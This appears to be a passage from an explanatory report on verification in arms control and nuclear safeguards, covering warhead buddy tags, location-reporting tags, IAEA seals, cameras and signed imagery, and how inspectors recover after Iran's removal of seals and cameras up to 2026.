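1. The inspectors name a site. From that moment, no warhead or tag may enter or leave it, and satellites or monitors at the gates watch for violations.
2. The owner sets out the tags and switches them on within a fixed time, too short to bring any in from another site.
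3. For the next 24 to 48 hours, a movement sensor in each tag records whether anyone moves it.
4. The inspectors arrive, confirm that each tag is authentic and check that nobody has opened it. A green light on the tag means that it has stayed in place for the whole period.
5. They look at the warheads without touching them and check that there is one tag for each.
6. They may also look into other spaces big enough for a warhead, and confirm that containers declared empty really are empty.

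In an example from Glaser and colleagues, a country declares 50 warheads at two sites but has 60. If each site has 30 warheads and 25 tags, the country will be five tags short wherever the inspectors go, and it can't bring five from the other site without setting off the inspectors' movement sensors. The country would do better to keep 30 tags at one site and 20 at the other. The first site would then pass, and a single random inspection would have only a 50 per cent chance of exposing the violation.

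The same system can protect an honest owner. If inspectors find warheads that are at an unexpected site, perhaps for maintenance, an equal number of tags shows that the warheads belong to the permitted stock. DeLand and colleagues suggest that two countries might agree on a limit without declaring how many warheads they have.

### Detecting whether someone has moved the tag

The movement sensor is the hardest part to build. It must detect a stealthy move without being triggered by vibration from machinery and passing vehicles. The team required an alarm if the tag had moved more than a metre and none if it had moved less than 75 centimetres, though they admit these figures were somewhat arbitrary.

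A sensor of this kind measures acceleration, from which a computer works out distance, and small errors grow quickly. The prototype's sensor cost $8,600 and could register about two millionths of the acceleration due to gravity. A constant error of that size, uncorrected for 24 hours, would produce a false distance of

½ × 0.0000196 × 86,400² ≈ 73,000 metres

A tag that had never left its shelf would seem to have travelled 73 kilometres, so the first version of the software assumed the tag was at rest until a jolt passed a threshold, and only then began tracking it. The Princeton team also tried a statistical method that looks for unusual vibration patterns without calculating distance. They tested it against industrial noise, but still needed to test it on slower vibrations and find the gentlest movement it could detect.

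The prototype combined this sensor with a small, cheap computer and six batteries that lasted a little over 24 hours. That is long enough for the shorter notice period but far short of the ten-year goal. The electronics were in a metal box with holes for seals and a small window that showed the lights. To prove that the tag was not a copy, the designers planned to attach Sandia's resin patch, the reflective particle tag, to it, so the patch would have been used in warhead inspections without touching a warhead.

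Three specialists reviewed the work, including Sabina Jordan, the lead engineer of the original buddy tag, and Keith Tolk, who had worked on the reflective particle tag. They warned that a cheat might move the tag a little, turn it round and move it again in the same direction, so that the recorded movements cancelled out. To prevent this, the software would have to track rotation as well as straight-line movement. The reviewers also asked whether a satellite positioning receiver costing less than $20 could replace the expensive sensor. It would be accurate only to a few metres, but inspectors mainly need to know that the tag did not come from a site many kilometres away. This seems sensible if the receiver can pick up a signal where the owner keeps the tags.

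The prototype left unresolved the two issues that the reviewers emphasized most. First, the seals and the box must withstand a determined attack, because a cheat who can open the tag can alter the sensor. Second, someone must watch the site between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival, because a buddy tag can show that no tag was brought in but not that no warhead was taken out. An owner with 30 warheads and 25 tags could remove five warheads during that time and pass the inspection. Such removals are harder to watch for with warheads than with missiles, and the project did not study how to do it.

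The prototype was a demonstration, not a finished inspection device. DeLand and colleagues give no rates for false alarms or missed movements. They call for more testing, a realistic exercise and a study of how someone might defeat the tag.

Even a perfect buddy tag would prove only that the site had enough tags for the items on display. Any tag can stand for any warhead, so an inspector can't use the tags to identify a particular warhead or to tell whether one seen last year is still there. This is partly deliberate, since it hides the movements of individual warheads. The tag also can't show that an item is genuine, which is why critics kept raising the problem of mock-ups.

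### Tags that report their location

Inspectors must visit a site to check a buddy tag. In 2022 three arms control researchers proposed an active tag that would reduce the need for visits by transmitting the location of a missile or launcher. They had in mind a new agreement to keep certain missiles out of parts of Europe, since the United States had withdrawn from the INF Treaty in 2019. The tag would show whether a weapon was inside or outside an agreed area, for example whether a Russian missile was west of the Urals, but it would not count missiles.

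The two sides would design the tag together, and the owner would attach it while the other side watched, at a place of the owner's choosing. There are several ways to find its location:

- A satellite positioning receiver is usually accurate to within 10 metres, but someone can feed it a false signal. Receivers with several antennas can detect some of these attacks.
- Satellites can locate the tag from its own transmission. This is accurate only to tens of kilometres, which is still enough to tell which side of the Urals it is on.
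- Movement sensors need no outside signal, but their errors could reach 300 kilometres in a day, so the owner would have to reset them regularly at known points.

The most serious objection, as with Fetter and Garwin's tank beacons, is that the tag's reports could guide an attack. In a crisis, the owner might fire its missiles first for fear of losing them. China has long resisted revealing details of its nuclear forces for a similar reason. To reduce this danger, the proposal suggests that the tag could report only "inside" or "outside", or send its position after a delay of several hours. A delay also leaves time to sort out a fault or an accidental violation, but an owner planning an attack could use those hours to move its missiles into place.

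Tags could also enable espionage, because months of location reports would reveal routines, exercises and repairs. The owner might want the right to withhold some records or switch the tag off, but switching it off in a crisis could cause the same alarm as silencing the tank beacons. Other countries might also intercept the reports, so the proposal would give each tag a short transmission range and relay its reports through a separate network.

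An inside-or-outside report seems a fair compromise for a large area such as European Russia, where the monitoring side doesn't need an exact position, but it would be much less useful for checking a single base. It would also have the usual weakness of a tag on a launcher or canister, which is that the owner could move the missile to an untagged launcher west of the Urals while the tag kept transmitting an accurate position from Siberia.

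## How does the IAEA know that a sealed item is unchanged between inspections?

Civil nuclear material is usually less secret than a warhead, so IAEA inspectors can often weigh it, measure its radiation and take samples. Their main difficulty is that there is a lot of it, and it stays in the owner's buildings for months or years without a visit. Between visits, they rely on containment and surveillance, which means physical barriers, seals and cameras that together show whether anything has moved.

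In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, about one for every eight seals verified. The IAEA reported working at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

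### One cylinder, from declaration to the next inspection

Consider a steel cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas. Suppose the operator declares that it holds 2,200 kilograms of the compound, and that 4.5 per cent of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium makes up about 67.6 per cent of the compound's weight, so the cylinder should contain

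2,200 × 0.676 × 0.045 ≈ 67 kilograms of uranium-235

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes the methods that inspectors would use to check this figure and preserve the result:

1. The inspector finds the cylinder on the operator's list and weighs it. Weight alone is not enough, because a cylinder of natural uranium could weigh the same and contain only about 11 kilograms of uranium-235.
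2. She measures the gamma rays coming through the wall to estimate the enrichment. Portable instruments are generally accurate to within a few per cent.
3. For some items she takes a sample, which a laboratory can usually analyse to better than 1 per cent. Someone could swap the sample on its way there, so the IAEA has a plastic container for sample vials with a random swirl pattern in the plastic. The laboratory has to cut it open to get the vial out.
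4. She passes a wire through the cylinder's closure, fastens the ends inside a metal seal, and records the seal's number and position.
5. A camera photographs the storage area at regular intervals while she is away.
6. At the next inspection, she examines the cylinder, the wire and the seal, and compares the pictures with the operator's account of what happened in the store. She then cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one with her.
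7. Staff at the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna compare markings inside the old seal with photographs from before its use. If they match and nobody finds signs of tampering, the original measurement still stands.

### What the seal preserves

With the seal in place, the inspector doesn't have to repeat the weighing and gamma measurement on every visit. Richter, in *Containment and Surveillance*, counts this among the most important functions of seals and cameras. The seal saves even more work when spent reactor fuel is stored in a thick-walled cask, which nobody intends to open for periodic stocktaking.

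An intact seal is useful only if inspectors also measure the contents, but the measurement does not always have to come first. The IAEA's equipment book describes a way to keep track of cylinders that inspectors have selected for measurement until they can finish measuring them. The record is of little use until then, but afterwards it links the result to the cylinder the inspector selected.

If a seal is broken, inspectors can't be sure that their earlier measurement of the item still holds. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the first goal of any return to Iran would be to check whether the seals there were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

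Richter says that safeguards agreements treat measurement and bookkeeping as the fundamental method, with seals and cameras as an aid. The negotiators had in mind reactors and fuel plants where inspectors could still reach the material. In a large plant, even good measurements leave a large margin of error. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has a capacity of 8 tonnes of plutonium a year (Fournier, 2016, *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*). An error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, ten times the approximate amount the IAEA uses for one nuclear weapon. Inspectors at such plants therefore have to put more weight on evidence that nothing left by an undeclared route.

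That evidence is hard to quantify. When inspectors measure a random sample, they can calculate their chance of detecting a given diversion. Richter notes that no such figure exists for a facility where inspectors make no quantitative measurements. To calculate one for a seal, they would need to know how likely a particular state was to defeat it undetected, and tests can give only a rough estimate of that.

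### How each seal proves its own identity

A cheat might cut off a seal and replace it with a copy, so every IAEA seal needs a feature that identifies that particular seal.

The metal cap seal was originally a US Internal Revenue Service seal, and the IAEA was using it by the autumn of 1966. Brookhaven National Laboratory later worked out how to strengthen it with solder. The present version has a copper cap that snaps onto a base and encloses the ends of the wire. Random scratches and smears of solder inside the cap identify each seal, and the IAEA records them before it issues the seal to an inspector. While the seal is closed, the operator can't see the pattern that a copy would have to match.

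The seal is cheap and robust, but the inspector can't see the pattern until she takes the seal off, and the final comparison happens in Vienna. By the time the comparison could reveal a counterfeit, she has left the site. The comparison is also laborious, and Fournier puts the number of these seals at about 16,000 a year. In 2011 the IAEA was working on a laser reader for the cap's surface and an electromagnetic probe for the wire, so that inspectors could do more of the checking on site.

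The Cobra seal is an optical-fibre seal that inspectors can check by photograph without removing it. When the inspector closes it, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the loop forms a pattern of bright and dark points. Unlike the metal cap, which has its pattern before use, the Cobra seal gets its pattern only when it is closed, so a replacement of the same make would have a different one. One version also has reflective particles in its plastic body. According to Fournier, inspectors use about 2,000 Cobra seals a year, usually alongside metal caps.

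On underwater containers, inspectors can replace one of the lid's bolts with a sealing bolt. It contains a random arrangement of metal discs, which an ultrasonic reader can recognise, and a separate part that breaks if anyone tries to remove the bolt. The reader can still identify a broken bolt, which helps the inspector tell a damaged original from a replacement. The IAEA expects these bolts to last for decades.

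Unlike these seals, electronic seals show when and how often someone opened them. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System sends a pulse of laser light round a fibre loop about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening. Its predecessor could store only ten openings, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013). In 1998 the IAEA required that a new seal store a thousand. An opening is not necessarily a violation, so inspectors compare the log with the operator's declared activities and look for undeclared openings or ones that lasted longer than the declared work required.

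This seal proves its identity with secret keys stored in its electronics. The fibre loop round the container physically links these keys to the object, a link that the number in Livermore's identity chip lacks. If the housing's switches or its lining of fine wires detect an attempt to open or drill it, the seal erases its keys. A backup battery keeps this protection working for about ten years, but the main batteries last only about two, so the seal needs regular service or outside power. A metal cap may be better for a store that nobody will enter for a long time.

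The IAEA has started to replace the metal cap with a seal that inspectors can check on the spot. In *Safeguarding the Future*, the IAEA asked companies and individuals to submit proposals by 27 July 2020. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes the difficulty of balancing cost, security and ease of use in a seal that other inspectorates would also have to accept. The resulting field verifiable passive seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and needs no tools, batteries or maintenance.

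The IAEA explained at a 2022 demonstration that the new seal's parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a handheld reader takes three reference photographs when the inspector attaches the seal, and the inspector compares new photographs with them on a later visit. The reader also records who attached the seal, where and when, details that inspectors used to write down by hand.

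By Bauder's first principle, an etched design is not secure in itself, so the seal's resistance to copying has to come from irregularities in the etching or from other protective features, which the IAEA understandably does not describe. The IAEA's assurance that nobody can replicate the parts undetected describes what it designed the seal to do. Checking seals on site also has the drawback that fewer may go back to a laboratory.

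By the time of the demonstration, the IAEA had made several of the new seals for early use and planned to expand their use from 2023. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA has since adopted the design. The IAEA plans to replace every copper and brass seal eventually, but its announcement gives no completion date. It will be a large job. Wagman's *Field verifiable passive seals* reports that the IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021. The total for all types of seal that year was 27,900.

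### Protecting the rest of the container

Inspectors also need evidence about the walls, the underside and the welds. According to the training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, containment is "as important as the seal that closes it" but still receives too little attention.

The IAEA can design the cabinets that hold its own instruments, and it uses tamper-indicating enclosures, whose surfaces retain evidence of cutting or drilling. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes several kinds. Anodised aluminium has a thin oxide layer with a different texture from the metal below, so a cut shows. Powder-coated paint is hard to repair invisibly, and optical fibres in a wall stop carrying light if someone severs them. Ordinary wear is a problem for any surface that inspectors judge by eye, because they have to decide whether a scratch is a sign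 of tampering or came from something like a forklift.

A nuclear operator's own casks and cylinders are harder to check, because the IAEA didn't design them and may not have permission to paint or alter them. One solution is to map the cracks, pits and dents along a weld with a laser scanner when the container enters service. Inspectors scan the weld again later, and if someone has cut and reclosed it, the two maps should differ. For metal containers, inspectors can instead measure how the wall responds to a changing magnetic field, since cutting, drilling or welding alters the response.

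Inspectors may also be able to wrap the whole container. *Current Research on Containment Technologies for Verification Activities*, by Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn, describes a conductive fabric from Oak Ridge National Laboratory with sensors that measure the electrical resistance between many points. In one test, the team cut a sheet about 30 centimetres square down the middle. The resistance rose by about 2.5 per cent during the cut, from 5.29 to 5.42 ohms, and went off the scale once the two halves separated. Because the rise during the cut was small and temperature also affects the reading, the sensors need careful calibration. The test used only one sheet and two sensors, so it does not show that a cover would work for years in a busy plant.

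### How a camera picture becomes evidence

Cameras help where seals are impractical, for example when workers move fuel every day, and they can also help explain a broken seal. The IAEA wants at least two pictures of any movement, because a single picture shows that an item has moved but not which way it is going. If the fastest possible removal takes ten minutes, the camera must take a picture at least every five minutes.

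A camera that takes a picture every five minutes takes 288 a day. One older IAEA camera could store up to 150,000 pictures, enough for about 17 months at that rate, but at one picture a second its memory would fill in less than two days. Inspectors also have to review the pictures. In the 1970s, Richter recalls, they sometimes developed the film in hotel bathtubs before projecting it slowly or frame by frame. Software can now pick out the pictures in which something moves. Recording only those scenes can reduce the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20, but inspectors then depend on the software to recognise movement.

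The operator controls the building and often the cables, so inspectors also need to know that a picture came from their camera and that nobody has changed it. A digital signature provides evidence of this:

- The camera computes a digest of the picture, like the digests described earlier for weapons declarations.
- It combines the digest with a private key, which never leaves the camera's protected core, to produce a signature.
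- Inspectors use a matching public key to check the signature. If someone has changed even one point in the picture, the check fails.

Signing the time and a running number along with each picture would also reveal missing or repeated pictures. Encryption, a separate step, stops outsiders from viewing the pictures.

Someone with the public key can check signatures but can't create them. The IAEA can therefore give the key to a national authority or a second inspectorate that shares the camera, without enabling either to forge pictures. The electronic seal described above uses shared secret keys instead, so anyone who can check its messages could also forge them.

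All of this depends on keeping the private key inside the camera. The IAEA's current cameras, which it began introducing in 2012, have an electronically sealed core containing the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the keys. Fournier counts three layers of cryptographic protection and several physical ones.

A valid signature proves only that the camera took the picture. If someone puts a false scene in front of the lens, the camera will sign that picture too. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser rangefinder to detect such interference, because a nearby obstruction gives the wrong distance. If the lights go out, the signatures are still valid but the pictures are too dark to be useful, so the IAEA developed a battery-powered lamp as a backup.

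### Telling hundreds of similar cylinders apart

A plant may have hundreds of cylinders that look alike. They move between storage, processing and shipping, so sealing each one at every stage would be impractical. An operator's serial number is easy to read, but the operator can put the same number on a second cylinder, as with the painted numbers on tanks.

The Laser Item Identification System, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed for the IAEA, uses a cylinder's surface as an intrinsic tag. According to the IAEA's equipment book, the small irregularities in the metal are unique to each cylinder and survive extreme conditions. An inspector first uses a portable unit to scan the cylinders that the plant intends to use over the coming months. A fixed unit later scans each cylinder as it passes between process areas and matches it with the stored record, without an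 inspector present.

The book gives no error rates for the scanner, so it is unclear how often it would miss a match or accept the wrong cylinder. More fundamentally, the scan identifies the steel cylinder but not the uranium inside it. Operators routinely empty and refill cylinders, which doesn't change the fingerprint, so inspectors need a seal, a camera or a new measurement to check the contents. The fingerprint does stop an operator from presenting one full cylinder twice under two numbers, or presenting a different cylinder under the number of one that inspectors have already measured.

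Spent fuel from Canadian-designed CANDU reactors needs another approach because these reactors discharge small bundles several times a day. Inspectors can read the bundles' identifying letters with a television camera that works under 15 metres of water. They can also enclose a stack of bundles and seal it with one ultrasonic bolt. Checking the bolt and the enclosure is much quicker than reading every bundle, but once the operator opens the stack to reach one bundle, inspectors can no longer rely on the seal to account for the others.

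### What if the seals are weaker than they look?

Independent tests, including those by Johnston's team at Los Alamos, have found that many seals are weaker than their users assumed. Safeguards planners respond to this in several ways, most of which are meant to reduce reliance on any one seal.

One way the IAEA checks that a sealed item is unchanged is to use two devices that work differently, so that the same fault or trick is unlikely to defeat both. For example, a fibre seal can be paired with a metal cap seal, or a seal with a camera. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reported the approval of a dual system of this kind for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

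Suppose a store has 400 casks and each device has a 5 per cent chance of failing by accident between inspections. With one device per cask, inspectors would lose track of about 20 casks. With two independent devices per cask, both would fail on only one cask on average, because 0.05 × 0.05 × 400 = 1. The calculation does not hold if the failures have a common cause, such as a power cut that stops both the camera and an electronic seal on the same supply.

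If inspectors accept a cask as unchanged whenever either the camera or the seal gives a good result, an operator could disable the camera, claim it failed by accident, and then have only the seal to defeat. Using two devices still makes cheating harder, but inspectors should be more suspicious if faults keep occurring in the same part of the store.

Random remeasurement helps because it does not depend on the seals. Suppose inspectors find the seals intact on all 200 cylinders and remeasure ten at random. If the operator has replaced the contents of 20 cylinders without leaving a trace on the seals, the inspectors have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, by the exact sampling formula given earlier. If the operator has replaced the contents of only one cylinder, the chance is 5 per cent. The IAEA's 2025 report calls better randomisation one of the keys to effective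 and efficient safeguards.

After use, every metal cap goes back to a laboratory in Vienna for another check, by specialists who have more time and better instruments than an inspector in a storage hall. Inspectors could also collect a random share of the seals that they can check in place and send them to the laboratory, as Tolk recommended for treaty tags.

The last response is to redesign the seals. Smartt and Gastelum warned in 2015 that newly available technologies could help attackers, so a seal that was strong when the IAEA introduced it may become weaker over time. The IAEA has an independent body assess each sealing system for weaknesses before authorising it. Specialists can also look for weaknesses during design, when they are easier to fix. When Sandia and Savannah River National Laboratory developed a ceramic seal that breaks into fragments under attack, a team of vulnerability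 reviewers worked alongside the designers through several versions. But some of the reviewers came from Sandia, which was also designing the seal, so outsiders would still need to test the finished product.

### Seals that the operator applies or removes

Inspectors can't be present every time an operator needs to close or open a container, so the IAEA sometimes lets the operator's staff attach a seal, which an inspector must verify before anyone removes it. In other cases an inspector attaches the seal and the operator removes it. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a Sandia study, explains that current practice allows operators to attach a seal or remove it, but not both.

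The rule ensures that an inspector either attaches or removes the seal. If the operator did both, it could record that it had sealed a full cask on Monday and opened the same cask on Wednesday, even though no inspector had seen the seal on any cask.

Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel will make this rule hard to follow. Workers will load the fuel into copper canisters at an encapsulation plant, put each canister in a transport cask, and send it to the repository. Someone has to seal the cask at the plant, and someone has to check and remove the seal on arrival. The Sandia study projects that this will happen roughly once a day for several decades. Under the present rule, the IAEA would need inspectors continuously at one site or the other.

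Inspectors can't go back and measure a canister once it is underground, so if a seal were in doubt, the IAEA would have only the last measurement before encapsulation and the record since then. Finch, Chernikova and colleagues, in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*, nevertheless think that the number of shipments will almost certainly require operators to both apply and remove the seals on transport casks.

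Each cask may need two independent seals. Cameras on the ship or truck, location tracking and a neutron detector on the cask could provide further evidence. The detector can run for more than eight weeks without service and would help show that the contents had not changed on the way. At the repository, radiation detectors and scales at the entrances could show whether a heavy canister had gone in or come out, although thick shielding makes the radiation harder to detect. A seal alone would not be enough to justify giving both tasks to the operator, but doing so seems defensible with these additions, as long as the IAEA controls the recording equipment and can inspect without warning.

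Inspectors would also like to identify each canister on arrival, in case someone has exchanged it for another. The canisters will be hard to tell apart because the operator will probably try to load them all with similar heat output and radiation. Engraving a number on the outside could start corrosion in a container meant to last for a very long time. Finch and colleagues describe three alternatives, none of them beyond the laboratory or prototype stage:

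- A reflective particle tag would be easy to apply, but nobody knows whether it would remain reliable over the decades of a repository's operation.
- Small cuts on the inside of the copper lid would leave the outer surface untouched. An ultrasonic scanner could read them in about five minutes, along with the random flow of copper in the weld, which would make a copy harder.
- A tungsten plate with a coded pattern of holes could sit under the lid, where gamma rays from the fuel would reveal the pattern. The signal would weaken as the fuel aged.

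Transport remains a gap in the system. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the ability to track moving casks without an inspector present as one of 17 top priorities for outside support.

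## What happens when seals are removed or inspectors lose access?

Suppose that in May an inspector measures and seals the uranium cylinder from the earlier example. In June the operator cuts the seal and keeps her out until December. Her measurement is still correct for May, but it no longer shows what is in the cylinder, because the operator has had six months to empty it, refill it or replace it.

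### How inspectors recover from a gap

To recover, inspectors have to go back to the material itself:

1. They recount. The owner declares what it has now and where, and the inspectors compare this with the last list they trust.
2. They remeasure. A tag may still identify the cylinder, but the seal no longer vouches for the contents.
3. They reconstruct the gap. They take the operating records for the missing months and check whether the old inventory, plus everything the records show, leads to the new one.
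4. They apply new seals, restart the cameras and take a new reference reading.

Reconstruction works fairly well for uranium, because whatever enters an enrichment plant has to come out as product or as waste, apart from small losses. If a plant processes F kilograms of uranium, the amount of product P should be

P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

where f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste. Suppose the records show that a plant processed 1,000 kilograms of 5 per cent uranium during the gap, and the waste measures 2 per cent. The plant should have made about 52 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium. If the operator can show only 40, about 12 are missing. The operator could understate the feed, but would then have to explain why so little 5 per cent uranium was left in the store.

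Centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium, have no such balance. A workshop that makes 500 and records 400 leaves no waste that would reveal the difference. Inspectors might compare the total with purchases of raw materials, but the owner keeps those records too. If the other 100 are in a tunnel, measuring the 400 will not reveal them. After a gap in monitoring, inspectors can therefore measure an item in front of them again, but they may never be able to confirm the total.

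### Seals broken in public

In August 2005 workers at a uranium plant in Isfahan, Iran, cut IAEA seals from the equipment and restarted production. Inspectors had attached the seals a few months earlier, while Iran was negotiating with Britain, France and Germany over limits on its nuclear programme. Iran notified the IAEA that it was removing them. The anthropologist Weichselbraun reconstructs what followed in *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*. Within days the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors held an emergency meeting, and in September it found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran removed more seals in January 2006, at its Natanz enrichment plant, and in February the board referred the case to the UN Security Council.

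It was clear without laboratory analysis what had happened to these seals, but the parties disagreed about what their removal meant. Western governments and newspapers took it as defiance, while Iran, in its letter to the IAEA, blamed the "broken promises" of its negotiating partners. Weichselbraun points out that Iran had also removed seals from research centrifuges in July 2004, without a comparable outcry. The political meaning of a broken seal therefore depends a good deal on the state of the negotiations.

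North Korea sent a similar signal in December 2002, when it removed IAEA seals and disabled cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, where about 8,000 spent fuel rods were in storage. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The IAEA knew immediately that it could no longer monitor the rods, but it had no way to track any plutonium that North Korea might extract from them.

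### Iran's cameras, 2021 to 2022

Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran let the IAEA monitor more than its ordinary safeguards agreement required, including the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped carrying it out altogether. Many of the cameras kept recording, but the IAEA could no longer view the footage, which it hoped to recover later to fill the gap in its records.

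That plan depended on equipment that the IAEA could not reach. In June 2021 an apparent attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, destroyed one of four cameras at a workshop in Karaj. Iran later showed the IAEA all four cameras, but the data storage device from the destroyed camera was missing. The newspaper Business Recorder reported that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, doubted that the footage was lost.

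In June 2022 the board censured Iran, and Iran had 27 cameras disconnected. Iran also removed a device that had let inspectors follow enrichment remotely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The Arms Control Association reported that Grossi said the two sides had three to four weeks before the gap in monitoring would be a "fatal blow" to restoring the 2015 deal. The Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, quoted him as saying that nobody could enter an agreement without knowing the baseline.

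The IAEA (2022) reported that inspectors took down the cameras at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Isfahan. They stored the cameras and recordings at those sites under IAEA seals, so the evidence meant to fill a gap in monitoring depended on another set of seals. Three years later, air strikes hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan, and some of the recordings may no longer exist.

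Even a complete set of recordings might not have been enough. In September 2022 Grossi told the board that the IAEA would first have to establish whether the recordings were comprehensive and accurate. It would then still face "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's stocks of centrifuges and heavy water, according to the Jewish Press (2022). There were also no recordings for the period after the cameras were removed.

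The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) treats this loss of knowledge as permanent. The loss covers the production and stock of centrifuges and two of their main parts, as well as heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, where they knew of more than 20,000 installed centrifuges, but they could not tell how many more Iran had built and kept elsewhere.

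### The enriched uranium after June 2025

Until June 2025 the IAEA knew much more about Iran's enriched uranium than about its centrifuges. Inspectors were at the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz on 11 June. Two days later Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA stopped its inspections at once. The United States later joined the attacks, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any material it moved out of a safeguarded site. Iran has still not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

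The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 per cent material. The IAEA estimated the other 8 kilograms, less than 2 per cent, from Iran's information and the plants' past operation. Inspectors can thus fairly easily estimate what a familiar plant produced during a short gap in verification.

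The 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as the approximate amount for one nuclear weapon, so this is enough for about ten. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes the uranium as a stockpile that Iran "maintains", but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, states that the agency can give no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

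The IAEA knows that Iran stored some of its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan before the strikes. The IAEA's February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), describes satellite images of regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The vehicles may have been clearing rubble or taking cylinders away, and it is hard to tell which from satellite images. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the tunnels had come under illegal military attack.

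The cylinders would be easy to move. Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) says they are about a metre long and 12 centimetres across, and estimates that 16 or more would hold all the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, says the agency has an accurate count of the tagged cylinders from just before the strikes, sorted by quantity and enrichment. Inspectors would therefore have a good list for a recount.

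Inspectors would also have to measure every cylinder. If the uranium were spread evenly over 16 of them, any two would contain about 33 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the amount needed for one weapon. If Iran had emptied two and put them back on the rack, inspectors who measured four at random would have only a 45 per cent chance of picking at least one of the empty ones.

The bombing may have made a complete recount impossible. Rauf warns that the strikes may have scattered some of the uranium, and that inspectors would have to search debris that could contain unexploded bombs. If Iran reported that a tenth of its 60 per cent enriched uranium was lost in the rubble, the missing material would contain about 26 kilograms of uranium-235, again roughly enough for one weapon. Inspectors would find it very hard to check this claim, even if it were honest.

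Inspectors have no earlier reading for a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

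### The dispute over access

The IAEA asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium, updated design information for the bombed plants, and talks on how inspectors could enter them. In September 2025 the two sides agreed on procedures in Cairo, but Iran declared the agreement void that November. Iran did let inspectors into undamaged sites. By late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, and the thirteenth was a building site with no nuclear material. (The Associated Press report that inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power plant since June 2025 conflicts with this list.)

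On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. Since then the IAEA has reported inspections only at Bushehr, in June and September. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by December 2026 it had not checked Iran's for nearly a year and a half.

In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four governments behind the resolution argued that the IAEA's statute required the referral after the board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025. They said the board had waited more than a year to give Iran a chance to cooperate. Two months after the referral, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA reported that it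 could not conclude "that there has been no diversion" of declared material, which is not the same as finding that Iran has diverted any.

The Associated Press reports that Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran has also asked the IAEA to keep information about its programme confidential. Grossi had already said in February that Iran is obliged to cooperate even while such threats remain.

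Iran has a serious security concern, because a current list of where its uranium is would help anyone planning another attack. But keeping the locations secret would also conceal a diversion, and the IAEA cannot tell from outside whether Iran is protecting its uranium or diverting it. In November the agency suggested that Iran start with gradual technical steps towards letting inspectors return.

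### Tagged factory equipment in Iraq

In the UN inspections in Iraq that began after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had to keep track of dual-use equipment as well as weapons. Dual-use equipment is ordinary industrial machinery that can also help to make weapons, and it is the closest parallel in arms control to commercial AI chips.

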